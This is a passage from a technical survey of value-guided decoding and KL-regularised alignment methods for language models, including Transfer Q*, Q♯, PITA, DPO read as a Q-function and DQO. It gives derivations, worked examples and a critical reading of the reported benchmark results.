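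### What the rollouts cost and achieve

In the experiments, Chakraborty and colleagues considered 10 candidate tokens at each step and let the aligned model complete the response once from each. One rollout per candidate gives a noisy estimate, yet a 500-token response still requires 5,000 rollouts. The rollouts get shorter as the response grows, but together they come to about 1.25 million tokens, enough for 2,500 complete responses. A response of the maximum length, 2,048 tokens, requires 20,480 rollouts and about 21 million tokens. Chakraborty and colleagues treat best-of-$N$ sampling as the oracle that their method tries to approach, but with this much compute, one could simply run best-of-$N$ with a very large $N$.

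A trained value network is far faster to use. *Length Value Model* (2026) uses a network that predicts the remaining length of a response. Scoring the most likely tokens with it at every step took 4.55 times as long as plain generation, and skipping the steps where the language model was already fairly sure of the next token reduced this to 1.90 times.

GPT-4 rated the quality of paired responses to 300 prompts on a scale of 1 to 10. The three settings used different datasets and different aligned models with about 7 billion parameters. ARGS, one of the baselines, applies the reward model directly to unfinished text. The figures are the percentages of prompts on which Transfer Q* won or tied.

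| Transfer Q* compared with | UltraFeedback | Helpful and harmless dialogue | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled Decoding (approximate version) | 66.7 | 65.3 | 67.3 |
| Aligned model without steering | 70.7 | 77.3 | 70.0 |
| ARGS on the aligned model | 68.0 | 71.3 | 74.0 |

Counting ties as successes inflates the method's success rate. If two equally good methods tied on 20% of prompts, each would have a win-or-tie rate of 60%. With 300 prompts, the sampling error is about 5 points in either direction.

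The comparison with Controlled Decoding has a more basic weakness, which is that the original code was unavailable and Chakraborty and colleagues used an approximate version without a trained scorer. Since the trained scorer is the core of Controlled Decoding, the rates of 65% to 67% don't show which method is better. The comparison with the unsteered aligned model is more useful, and it suggests that the rollouts help.

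For indirect transfer, the researchers altered the reward model or replaced it with another. The reweighted version had the highest average reward in each test. In the tests with an altered reward model, rollouts without reweighting did poorly, which supports the correction despite its noise. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) later used the estimate for steering under several rewards and called it the most prominent approximation of Q*.

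### Re-estimating values on the steered model's own text

A steered model generates better responses than the reference model, and it can supply the next set of rollouts. *Iterative Value Function Optimization for Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) turns this into a training loop. The reference model generates four responses to each prompt, and a value network learns to predict the final reward from every prefix, as in CD-FUDGE. The steered model then generates four new responses to each prompt, and the value network trains on those, while the language model's weights stay fixed throughout.

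The first round estimates the reference model's values, and the second estimates those of a model that is already steered. This also addresses coverage, because the network is now trained on the kind of text that steering produces. In the two-token example with $\beta=0.5$, the strength Liu and colleagues used to collect new responses, the second round raises the value of B from 0.10 to 0.45, which is still below A's 0.60. Further rounds change nothing because there is no later choice left to improve.

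A weaker penalty can instead leave a low estimate uncorrected. At $\beta=0.1$, the steered model would nearly always write c after B, so B's value should be almost 1. But the first round's values make the model choose B in only 0.7% of responses. Four samples per prompt would rarely include B, so the network's estimate for it would stay low. Liu and colleagues argue that new samples bring the data closer to what an optimal policy would write, but they do not prove that the loop reaches Q*.

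They tested the method on dialogue with Llama-3-8B as the language model and a value network of 1 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each method's responses with those of the unsteered model on 300 prompts:

| Method | Win rate against the unsteered model |
|---|---|
| FUDGE | 64.85% |
| IPO (a variant of DPO) | 66.55% |
| Value Augmented Sampling | 68.49% |
| DPO | 72.45% |
| Iterative value function optimization | 77.52% |

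The order is plausible, although each rate is uncertain by several points. An ablation measures the effect of iteration more directly, using a block-wise search that keeps several candidate texts and extends those with the highest values. In dialogue, the average reward was 2.8 after one round and 3.1 after two, and a third round added only 0.05. On summaries, the unsteered model scored 3.2, and the score rose to 4.25 after one round of training and 4.3 after two, so almost all of the improvement came from the reference model's values.

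Steering at every token took 2.7 times as long as steering at every fourth token on summaries, and 4.4 times as long in dialogue. Liu and colleagues steered at every fourth token in dialogue because it achieved a comparable reward. On summaries, they steered at every second token.

Another experiment suggests that training on a better model's responses does not always produce better values. Liu and colleagues trained one value network on responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and another on responses from an uncensored version, then used each to defend both models against prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The uncensored model answered 65.3% of the prompts safely on its own, 81.0% with the aligned model's values and 86.2% with its own. The aligned model answered 92.9% safely on its own, 96.1% with its own values and 97.5% with the uncensored model's, though the last two rates differ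 by fewer than three of the 200 test prompts. Liu and colleagues offer the sensible explanation that the uncensored model's responses were more varied and so gave the network more to learn from.

Even with unlimited data, no number of rounds would produce soft Q*, because each round averages only the reward and omits the KL penalties for later tokens. In the two-token example at $\beta=0.1$, a loop that sampled B often enough would converge to a value of about 1.00 for B, whereas soft Q* is 0.77.

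## Computing the soft optimal Q-function from the reference model's rewards

For ordinary text generation, soft Q* depends only on the rewards of the reference model's own completions, averaged in the right way. It can therefore be computed without knowing the optimal policy, even though it includes KL penalties for later tokens, which depend on how the optimal policy would continue. Zhou and colleagues presented a training method based on this fact, called Q♯ ("Q-sharp"), at NeurIPS 2025.

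### An average of exponentials

The derivation starts from the soft Bellman equations in the first section. In text generation, $Q^*_\beta(s,a)=V^*_\beta(sa)$, so the value of a state is

$$V^*_\beta(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{V^*_\beta(sa)/\beta}.$$

Dividing by $\beta$ and exponentiating both sides removes the logarithm:

$$e^{V^*_\beta(s)/\beta}=\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{V^*_\beta(sa)/\beta}.$$

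The right-hand side is an ordinary average over the reference model's next token. The exponentiated value of a text is thus the average of the exponentiated values one token later, and each of those is an average over the token after that. At the end of the text, the value is simply the reward. All the averages therefore merge into a single one over complete responses:

$$Q^*_\beta(s,a)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\big|\,s,a\big].$$

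The expectation is over all the reference model's possible completions of the text $sa$. The formula doesn't include the optimal policy or the later penalties. Zhou and colleagues credit the result to earlier work dating back to 2018.

In principle, one can estimate soft Q* by letting the frozen reference model finish the text many times, exponentiating the rewards, averaging the results and taking the logarithm. This average needs no bootstrapping, and neither does the plain average of the same rewards, which Controlled Decoding estimates.

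The penalty strength $\beta$ determines how heavily the formula weights high-reward completions. When $\beta$ is large, the formula gives approximately the mean reward plus the variance divided by $2\beta$. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the result approaches the reward of the best completion. When rewards vary, the result exceeds their mean because the steered model can choose among the completions later, although the penalty for diverging from the reference model reduces the gain.

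### The tree example

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small tree. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. On the right branch, the reference model receives 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model takes each branch half the time and $\beta=0.1$.

The reference model's values are 0.1 for the left branch and 0.05 for the right, so Controlled Decoding goes left with probability $e^{1}/(e^{1}+e^{0.5})$, or 62%. The soft Q* value of the right branch is $0.1\times\ln(0.05\,e^{10}+0.95)\approx0.70$, which raises the probability of going right to more than 99%.

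| β | Soft Q* of the right branch | Probability of the right branch, soft Q* | Probability of the right branch, reference values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.91 | over 99.9% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 99.8% | 38% |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 63% | 46% |
| 1 | 0.08 | 49.6% | 49% |

As $\beta$ falls, Controlled Decoding puts more probability on the wrong branch, while soft Q* puts more on the correct one. Zhou and colleagues prove that in the limit Controlled Decoding always goes left and earns 0.1, while the soft Q* policy earns 1.

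When $\beta$ is above about 0.73, soft Q* also prefers the left branch. This is correct because reliably earning the reward of 1 after turning right requires a divergence of about 3, and the penalty on that divergence outweighs the reward when $\beta$ is this large.

Zhou and colleagues also use the tree to argue that Controlled Decoding moves further from the reference model if the reference model seldom goes left. Their proof includes only the divergence at the first branch. After turning right, the soft Q* policy must also raise the probability of the winning completion from 0.05 to nearly 1, which adds $\ln 20\approx3.0$ to its divergence. When both steps are counted, Controlled Decoding has the larger divergence only if the reference model goes left less than one-twentieth as often as it goes right. With equal branches and $\beta=0.1$, the soft Q* policy diverges three times as much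 as Controlled Decoding, 3.7 compared with 1.2, but its reward minus the penalty is still much higher, at 0.63 compared with 0.32.

### Learning the whole reward distribution

A network could learn the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ by direct regression, but at $\beta=0.1$ the rewards 0 and 1 become targets of 1 and 22,026. Zhou and colleagues instead train a network to predict the distribution of the rewards that follow each token, and then calculate the average from its prediction. If an answer is either right or wrong, the network returns one number, the probability of success, and the loss is the cross-entropy of an ordinary classifier. For other rewards, they propose dividing the range into bins and predicting a probability $p_i$ for each bin with reward $z_i$. Steering then multiplies each token's reference probability by

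$$\sum_i p_i\,e^{z_i/\beta}$$

and rescales the results to sum to 1.

The reward distribution does not depend on $\beta$, so a developer can train one network and choose the penalty strength afterwards. ILQL also lets developers change $\beta$ after training, but it only rescales the same values. Values computed from the reward distribution change with $\beta$, as soft Q* requires. In the tree, the same network would send the model to the right at $\beta=0.1$ and slightly more often to the left at $\beta=1$.

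To improve coverage of the texts that steering produces, Q♯ collects data in rounds, and each new training text has two writers:

1. The algorithm picks a random position in the response.
2. The steered model writes up to that position.
3. The reference model writes the rest, and the finished response receives its reward.
4. Every unfinished text from the switch onwards enters the dataset with that reward.
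5. The network trains on the data from all rounds so far, which changes the steered model for the next round.

The steered model writes the opening so that the network trains on the kind of text it will meet in use. The reference model writes the ending because the identity holds only for its completions. Texts from before the switch stay out of the dataset because steered tokens follow them. In the iterative method at the end of the previous section, the steered model writes the whole response, so the function being estimated changes with every round. In Q♯ only the openings change, so the function stays the same. Zhou and colleagues took the idea of collecting data this way from DAgger, a 2011 imitation learning algorithm that trains a learner on the situations its own actions lead to.

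For their main experiments, they started the value network from Llama 3.2 1B, sampled 16 answers to each training question and ran two rounds, after which accuracy stopped improving. They dropped questions whose answers were all correct or all wrong, which shifts the estimates somewhat towards the middle. For instance, a question with a 5% success rate is kept only if at least one of its 16 answers is correct, and in those cases about 9% of the answers are correct on average.

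Like Han and colleagues, they score only the 20 most likely next tokens. They put all 20 candidates into one input and prevent them from attending to each other, so steering adds only one pass through the small network per generated token.

No training scheme can make up for good completions that are missing from the samples. If the reference model completes the right branch of the tree 20 times, there is a 36% chance that it never earns the reward, in which case the estimated value is 0 instead of 0.70. A network reduces this problem by learning from many similar texts at once, but a smaller $\beta$ makes it worse. At $\beta=0.03$, a text has a soft value of 0.5 even if the reference model earns a reward of 1 only once in 17 million attempts. This is why the number of samples Q♯ needs, according to a theorem by Zhou and colleagues, depends on how often the reference model succeeds.

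### Right-or-wrong rewards

All the mathematics experiments use a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the reference model would succeed with probability $p$ after choosing a token, the identity becomes

$$Q^*_\beta(s,a)=\beta\log\big(1+p\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)\big).$$

But $p$ is also the reference model's average reward, which Controlled Decoding estimates. With such rewards, Q♯ and Controlled Decoding differ only in how they turn the same estimate into token probabilities. Controlled Decoding multiplies the reference probability by $e^{p/\beta}$, while Q♯ multiplies it by $1+p(e^{1/\beta}-1)$, which is nearly proportional to $p$ when $\beta$ is small.

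Both factors increase with $p$, so both methods rank the tokens in the same order. The mistake in the tree cannot happen here, because it requires a branch that reliably gives a reward between those for failure and full success. The methods still differ in how strongly they favour the better token. At $\beta=0.1$, if one token leads to success 90% of the time and another 50%, Controlled Decoding multiplies the odds in favour of the better one by 55 and Q♯ by 1.8. If the success rates are 2% and 0.1%, the factors are 1.2 and 19, respectively. Controlled Decoding thus changes the odds a lot when either token would probably lead to success, but very little when both will probably fail.

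This also limits how far Q♯ can move from the reference model. As $\beta$ approaches 0, exact steering produces the reference model's correct answers in their original proportions. If the reference model solves a question with probability $p$, the divergence never exceeds $\ln(1/p)$, which is about 0.7 for a success rate of 50%. Controlled Decoding has no such limit, because a small $\beta$ makes it choose the highest-rated token at every step, even when other tokens would also lead to a correct answer. For right-or-wrong rewards, Q♯ with a small $\beta$ steers almost exactly as FUDGE does, because FUDGE multiplies each token's probability by a classifier's estimate of success. In this setting, Q♯ mainly adds a different way of collecting data.

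### Results on mathematics problems

Zhou and colleagues tested Q♯ on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on 500 competition problems from MATH. The reference models were 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, both released in 2024. They measured accuracy as the percentage of problems solved with one sampled answer.

| Problems and model | Unsteered accuracy | Controlled Decoding accuracy | Q♯ accuracy | Controlled Decoding KL | Q♯ KL |
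|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Compared with Controlled Decoding, Q♯ reduced the KL divergence by 51% to 68% but raised accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.2 points. The sampling error of a single accuracy figure is about 1 point on GSM8K and 2 on MATH, so none of the four accuracy gains is convincing alone. But Q♯ was more accurate every time, including when the researchers took the most common of eight answers. One would expect a much lower KL and slightly higher accuracy if the two methods rank tokens alike but differ in how far they shift the reference model's probabilities.

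Q♯ kept its advantage over Controlled Decoding when Zhou and colleagues varied $\beta$ for both methods on GSM8K validation problems, achieving higher accuracy at the same divergence. With a weak penalty, Controlled Decoding moved so far from the reference model that it solved fewer problems than the unsteered model, while Q♯ remained stable.

A small network can also steer a much larger model, although the benefit varies. A 1-billion-parameter network raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter network raised it to 64.1%. The same networks raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy from 45.6% to only 46.4% and 46.7%, and its majority-vote accuracy over eight answers fell slightly, from 55.6% to 55.5% and 55.3%.

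The value network was at least as useful for judging finished answers as for steering. On GSM8K with Llama 3 8B, the unsteered model wrote eight answers and the network picked the one with the highest predicted chance of being correct. This solved 85.9% of the problems, compared with 78.4% for a single steered answer. When the steered model wrote the eight answers, this method solved 86.0%. On MATH with Llama 3.1 8B, it solved 54.0% with or without steering. Steering therefore helps most when there is time for only one answer. It still added 0.7 points on GSM8K and 1.4 on MATH when the researchers summed the network's scores for identical final answers and chose the answer with the highest total.

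The ablations measure accuracy on validation problems. Accuracy is higher on these than on the test problems (68.5% compared with 46.7% on MATH), so only the differences between ablations are informative.

| Version of Q♯ | GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | MATH, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, two rounds | 83.5 | 68.5 |
| One round | 82.3 | 67.4 |
| One round, squared error instead of cross-entropy | 81.4 | 65.4 |
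| One round, values for the whole vocabulary at once | 81.4 | 66.4 |
| One round, only one unfinished text per response | 80.5 | 64.5 |

Training on every unfinished text after the switch helped most, adding 1.8 points on GSM8K and 2.9 on MATH. Scoring one extended text at a time worked better than scoring the whole vocabulary with a single output layer, as Han and colleagues had found.

The second round and the classification loss each added about 1 to 2 points. Controlled Decoding, as originally designed, has neither, and Q♯ beats it in accuracy by no more than that. The accuracy results are therefore little evidence that soft Q* is the better exponent. A direct test would apply both steering rules to the same trained network.

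### The star-graph task

Another experiment concerns a shortcut learned in pre-training. A star graph consists of several paths of equal length that meet at a central node. The language model reads a shuffled list of the graph's connections, a start node and a goal, and has to write the path from the start to the goal. Only the first step is difficult, because only one path leads to the goal, and after that the model can follow the connections. Ordinary next-token training teaches it to guess the first node and then follow that path, so with five paths it succeeds one time in five.

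Zhou and colleagues pre-trained GPT-2 models on 200,000 graphs and tried to correct the habit with another 200,000. *PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) repeats the experiment and reports the percentage of new graphs each method solved. REINFORCE is a basic policy-gradient method, and RPO is a variant of DPO for reasoning tasks.

| Method | 2 paths, length 5 | 5 paths, length 5 | 3 paths, length 8 |
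|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 49.9 | 19.8 | 33.2 |
| REINFORCE | 49.2 | 13.1 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 37.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RPO | 49.7 | 19.9 | 33.5 |
| Controlled Decoding | 99.9 | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| Q♯ | 99.9 | 97.0 | 98.6 |

The value-based methods nearly solve the task, while the methods that adjust the language model's weights never do better than guessing. DPO lowered the probabilities of both the correct and incorrect paths. Zhou and colleagues suggest that such a shortcut is hard for a transformer to unlearn once it has learned it. A separate value network corrects the model's choice at the first node without removing the shortcut.

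The experiment is good evidence for steering with a separate network, at least on a task designed to make next-token training fail. It gives no evidence that using soft Q* is better than using the reference model's values, since Controlled Decoding did slightly better than Q♯. The reward is again 0 or 1, so the same first node is best under both methods. Both were also trained on fixed pairs of correct and incorrect paths, so the task doesn't test Q♯'s rounds of data collection.

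### When chance decides part of the outcome

The identity requires that each token lead to one definite next state. When a user's reply comes in between, soft Q* is the plain average $\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V^*_\beta(s')]$ over the possible replies. The derivation exponentiates this quantity and would then need

$$e^{\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V^*_\beta(s')]/\beta}=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[e^{V^*_\beta(s')/\beta}\big].$$

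By Jensen's inequality, the right-hand side is larger whenever the replies differ in value. This is why the formula gave the fair coin in the first section a value of 0.93 instead of 0.5 at $\beta=0.1$.

The error can change what the model does. Suppose a sales agent can make a safe offer with a reward of 0.9 or a risky offer that the customer accepts half the time, with a reward of 1 if accepted and 0 if not. The reference model makes each offer equally often. At $\beta=0.1$, an agent using the identity makes the risky offer 58% of the time and gets an average reward of 0.67. With the correct values, it makes the risky offer 2% of the time and gets an average reward of 0.89.

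This fault was known long before anyone applied the formula to language models. Levine (2018) warned in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that such values favour extremely risky actions as long as they have some chance of a high reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the error to an implicit assumption that the agent can influence its environment.

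The remedy is to take exponential averages only over the model's own tokens and plain averages over everything else. The two kinds of average then alternate from turn to turn, so they can no longer be combined into one. Within a single turn, the identity still holds if the expected value after the user's reply replaces the reward. But that value must then be estimated for every turn, which is likely to bring back bootstrapping. A noisy rater causes the same problem even for single answers, because the formula treats random variation in the rating as something the model can control.

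Ignoring the problem can also greatly increase the number of samples needed. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, constructs a choice between a safe option worth a quarter of the maximum total reward $H$ and a gamble on nearly the full amount. When $H/\beta=32$, the risk-seeking formula gives the gamble a higher value than the safe option if its chance of success is one in nine million, and a lower value if the chance is zero. Any method needs millions of samples to tell these two cases apart, but the correct soft values barely differ between them. In simulations with $H/\beta$ up to 20, eight samples per action were enough to estimate the correct policy's choice with an average error below 0.1.

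### Learning from preferences without a reward model

Where there are only human comparisons, Q♯ needs a reward model before it can start. PITA, short for Preference-Guided Inference-Time Alignment, does without one. Bobbili and colleagues start from the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the difference between two rewards the log-odds of the preference. If $P(y)$ is the probability of preferring a completion $y$ to some fixed completion $y_0$, then

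$$r(y)=r(y_0)+\log\frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}.$$

Substituting this into the identity gives soft Q* in terms of preferences:

$$Q^*_\beta(s,a)=r(y_0)+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}\,\middle|\,s,a\right].$$

$y_0$ is the completion that the reference model writes from $s$ if it always picks its most likely token. The reward of $y_0$ is unknown, but it is the same for every candidate token at $s$, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled.

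Training resembles that of Q♯. The steered model writes up to a random position, the reference model writes $y_0$ and several sampled completions from there, and a small network learns to predict how often the sampled ones win. This last step is an approximation, because the formula requires the average of a steep function of $P(y)$, but the network learns the average of $P(y)$ itself. Bobbili and colleagues call this certainty equivalence, which means treating an uncertain quantity as if it always equalled its mean.

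In the tree example, this removes the advantage of soft Q*. Suppose that $y_0$ has a reward of 0. A completion with a reward of 1 then wins 73% of comparisons and one with a reward of 0 wins half, so the right branch wins 51.2% on average. The left branch, which always has a reward of 0.1, wins 52.5%. These win rates convert back to rewards of 0.05 for the right branch and 0.10 for the left. At $\beta=0.1$, the model then goes left 63% of the time, almost exactly as Controlled Decoding does. PITA's theorem is about soft Q*, but its implementation estimates something closer to the reference model's ordinary values.

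The results on GSM8K with Llama 3 8B fit this account. "Q♯ with a learned reward" first trains a reward model on the preference data.

| Method | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, most common of eight | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 69.1 | 85.8 | none |
| Q♯ with true rewards | 78.4 | 88.1 | 2.65 |
| Q♯ with a learned reward | 67.2 | 78.1 | 2.48 |
| PITA | 77.1 | 86.2 | 6.15 |

PITA's accuracy comes within 1.3 points of that of Q♯ with true rewards, but its KL divergence is more than twice as high. Controlled Decoding had similar results, with an accuracy of 77.8% and a KL of 6.39. Bobbili and colleagues attribute PITA's higher divergence to the language model that judged some of the comparisons. The approximation is another plausible cause, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

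PITA beat Q♯ with a learned reward by 10 points, and steering with that reward was worse than not steering. But both methods relied on the answer key. A correct answer automatically beat a wrong one, and a language model trained for mathematics chose between answers only when both were correct or both were wrong. The result shows that the reward model was a weakness here, but it is little evidence of how the methods would handle noisy human judgements. Both methods also depended heavily on the second round of training. After one round, PITA's accuracy was 74.8% with a KL of 18.4, and Q♯ with a learned reward reached only 49.9%, though its reward model had seen half as much data.

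On the star graphs, PITA solved between 99.7% and 99.97% of the new cases, with the correct path serving as $y_0$. In a sentiment task with graded rewards, TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, continued the openings of 5,000 film reviews, and a classifier scored how positive the results were, mostly from -3 to 3. The unsteered model averaged -0.52. Q♯, which used the classifier's scores as its reward, averaged 0.22, and PITA, which learned only from which of two continuations had scored higher, averaged 0.01. Their divergences were similar, at 7.5 and 7.3. Q♯ with a learned reward averaged -0.44, barely better than the unsteered model.

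## Training the language model to be its own Q-function

The steering methods in the last two sections keep the language model frozen and run a second network at every token. A model that encoded the values in its own probabilities could generate text without the second network. Q-SFT tries to do this by making each probability the product of a behaviour probability and a value. The methods below instead use a rule that follows exactly from the KL penalty.

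### The link between probabilities and values

Write $d_\pi$ for a policy's log-ratio to the reference model, scaled by the penalty strength:

$$d_\pi(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)}.$$

Taking logarithms in the closed-form solution from the first section shows that for the optimal policy, this equals $Q^*_\beta(s,a)-V^*_\beta(s)$. In text generation, the Q-value of a token is the value of the extended text, so

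$$d_{\pi^*}(s,a)=V^*_\beta(sa)-V^*_\beta(s).$$

The log-ratio of a token is therefore the change in value that the token causes. Adding up the log-ratios from position $t$ to the last token $T$ cancels all the values in between:

$$\sum_{k=t}^{T}d_{\pi^*}(s_k,a_k)=r(x,y)-V^*_\beta(s_t).$$

In the two-token example at $\beta=0.1$, the soft value of the prompt is 0.717, and the log-ratios are as follows:

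| Response | First token | Second token | Sum | Reward minus 0.717 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then anything | -0.117 | 0 | -0.117 | -0.117 |
| B, then c | 0.053 | 0.230 | 0.283 | 0.283 |
| B, then d | 0.053 | -0.770 | -0.717 | -0.717 |

The last response receives no reward, and the log-ratios attribute this to d rather than B, since B was a good opening. The equation holds for every response that the reference model can produce, whatever its source, so it is attractive for offline learning.

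It also works in reverse. Suppose some policy $\pi$ and some function $V$ satisfy $d_\pi(s,a)=V(sa)-V(s)$ for every token of every possible text, with $V$ equal to the reward at the end. The probabilities at $s$ must sum to 1, which forces

$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{V(sa)/\beta}.$$

This is the soft Bellman equation, so $V$ is soft V* and $\pi$ is the optimal policy. A training loss can therefore penalise violations of the link at each token in the data. The loss does not need a maximum over the vocabulary, because requiring the probabilities to sum to 1 serves the same purpose.

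### Reading a DPO model as a Q-function

The original derivation of DPO treats a whole response as a single action. Rafailov and colleagues derived the method again from the token-level process. At the optimum, the reward of a response is $V^*_\beta(x)$ plus the sum of its log-ratios. The preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$ have the same prompt, so $V^*_\beta(x)$ cancels from the Bradley-Terry model, and the loss becomes

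$$-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_t d_\theta(s^w_t,a^w_t)-\sum_t d_\theta(s^l_t,a^l_t)\Big).$$

This is the usual DPO loss, so the algorithm stays the same. But each term of the sums can now be read as an estimate of one token's soft advantage.

The supporting lemma establishes a one-to-one correspondence between reward functions, which may be nonzero at every token, and soft optimal Q-functions. Given the reward, one can compute the Q-values backwards from the end of the text. Given the Q-values, one can recover the reward of a token as $Q(s,a)-V(sa)$, where $V$ is the softened maximum of the Q-values one token later. Two different rewards can't share a Q-function because, at the first place they differ when working back from the end, all later values agree, so the Q-values must differ. This argument relies on the fact that a growing text never returns to an earlier state.

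The lemma is the basis for the first section's claim that any language model is optimal for some reward. For any policy $\pi$, if the reward for each token is $d_\pi(s,a)$, then $\pi$'s expected reward minus its KL penalty is exactly zero, and every other policy's is negative. The claim is weaker than it sounds, because even a model that writes nonsense is optimal for a reward that favors nonsense. Whether the reward resembles what people want depends entirely on the training.

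Different token-level rewards can also produce the same preferences. If $\Phi$ is any function that is zero on finished texts, adding $\Phi(sa)-\Phi(s)$ to each token's reward shifts the total for all responses to a prompt by the same amount, so neither the preferences nor the optimal policy changes. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, among the rewards that differ only in this way, DPO can always represent the one in which each token's reward is its advantage. DPO can therefore, in principle, express any preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model.

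### What the reading does not show

A trained model's log-ratios are soft advantages for the intended reward only if training has reached the optimum. The DPO loss constrains these log-ratios loosely, because each comparison fixes only the difference between two sums that may each have hundreds of terms.

Suppose the data in the two-token example compare only "B, then c" with responses that begin with A. At $\beta=0.1$ the correct margin is 0.4, the difference in reward. A model can produce this margin by raising the probability of B from 50% to 98% and leaving the second token's probabilities unchanged. It then fits every comparison perfectly, but it nearly always writes B followed by d. Its expected reward is 0.11, compared with 0.35 for the reference model. Comparisons that included "B, then d" would reveal the error.

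The labels can also prevent training from reaching the optimum. If one response in a pair is always preferred, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite set of log-ratios minimises it.

Another difficulty is that DPO often makes the preferred responses less likely. Rafailov and colleagues explain why with a short identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[d_\pi(s,a)\big]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)(s).$$

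As soon as the policy departs from the reference model, its average log-ratio must fall on text typical of that model. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred responses, which makes those responses typical. DPO then lowers the probability of both responses in a pair while widening the gap between them. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, the log-ratios of preferred responses fell during DPO if the model had first been fine-tuned this way, and stayed above zero otherwise. The lost probability has to go to responses outside the data, for which there are no comparisons.

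The direct evidence for token-level credit is suggestive but limited. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, an open model from 2023, to summarise Reddit posts, and then inserted errors into correct summaries. In one summary, they changed a salary offer from $38,000 to $250,000 and an entry-level job to a management position. The log-ratios changed at the wrong words and hardly anywhere else. The researchers show three such examples and call for a larger study.

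Rafailov and colleagues also tested whether search improves the model's output. If the probabilities already contain the values, the most likely continuation is also the one with the highest reward and future value, counting the reference model's log-probabilities. Beam search looks for it by keeping several candidate texts and extending the most likely ones. GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the dataset's preferred ones 10 to 15% more often when the search used five beams instead of one. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and GPT-4 preferred them less often. A model trained with PPO similarly improved with two beams and got worse with more. Rafailov and colleagues interpret the decline as over-optimisation of an imperfect reward. They don't report beam search results for the model before preference training, so part of the gain may come from beam search itself.

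### Fitting the link at every token

Other methods train the link directly on responses with rewards, so they need no pairs. For a response $y$ and a position $t$, define the error

$$e_t=r(x,y)-\sum_{k=t}^{T}d_\theta(s_k,a_k)-V(s_t).$$

The optimal policy makes this error zero at every position. The three methods below reduce this error or a closely related one. They differ mainly in where they store $V$ and where the training texts come from.

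| | Direct Q-function Optimization | ShiQ | KL-regularised Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of $V$ | separate network | level of the model's own logits | small added head |
| Training texts | fixed dataset | fixed dataset | new responses from the current model |
| Target | final reward minus later penalties | final reward minus later penalties | mixture that includes current estimates |
| Correction for another writer's texts | capped weights | none | none needed |
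| Comparison with PPO on language models | no | no | yes |

### A separate value network

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*, started from soft actor-critic, a method from robot control that trains a policy, a Q-function and a value function. Their version, DQO, drops the Q-network and computes $Q$ as $d_\theta(s,a)+V_\phi(s)$, where $V_\phi$ is a separate value network. The two remaining networks minimise

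$$L_\pi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_D\Big[w(y)\sum_t\big(G_{t+1}-d_\theta(s_t,a_t)-V_\phi(s_t)\big)^2\Big],$$
$$L_V(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_D\Big[w(y)\sum_t\big(G_t-V_\phi(s_t)\big)^2\Big].$$

As in Value Augmented Sampling, the target $G_t$ blends the final reward with value estimates at later positions, but it also subtracts later log-ratios. Training treats $G_t$ as a fixed number. At $\lambda=1$, it is the final reward minus all the later log-ratios. Both squared errors then equal $e_t^2$, and the two losses differ only in which network is updated to reduce it.

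Ji and colleagues got their best results at $\lambda=1$, where the target contains no value estimates. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.95 cut greedy accuracy on GSM8K from 64.5% to 60.2%. At that setting, the final reward has a weight of only 0.6% for a token 100 positions earlier, so most of the training signal comes from the network's own value estimates.

$V_\phi$ should average over the current policy's continuations, but the dataset contains the reference model's. DQO corrects for this by giving each response a weight $w(y)$, the ratio $\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$ capped at $e\approx2.7$ to prevent extreme updates. Without the weight on the policy loss, sampled accuracy on GSM8K was at most 60.2%, compared with 64.0% for the full method. The cap doesn't stop weights from becoming very small. Once the model has made a wrong answer very unlikely, that answer's weight is almost zero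 and it drops out of training. Ji and colleagues present learning from wrong answers as a strength of DQO, but this learning happens mostly while the model still tends to write them.

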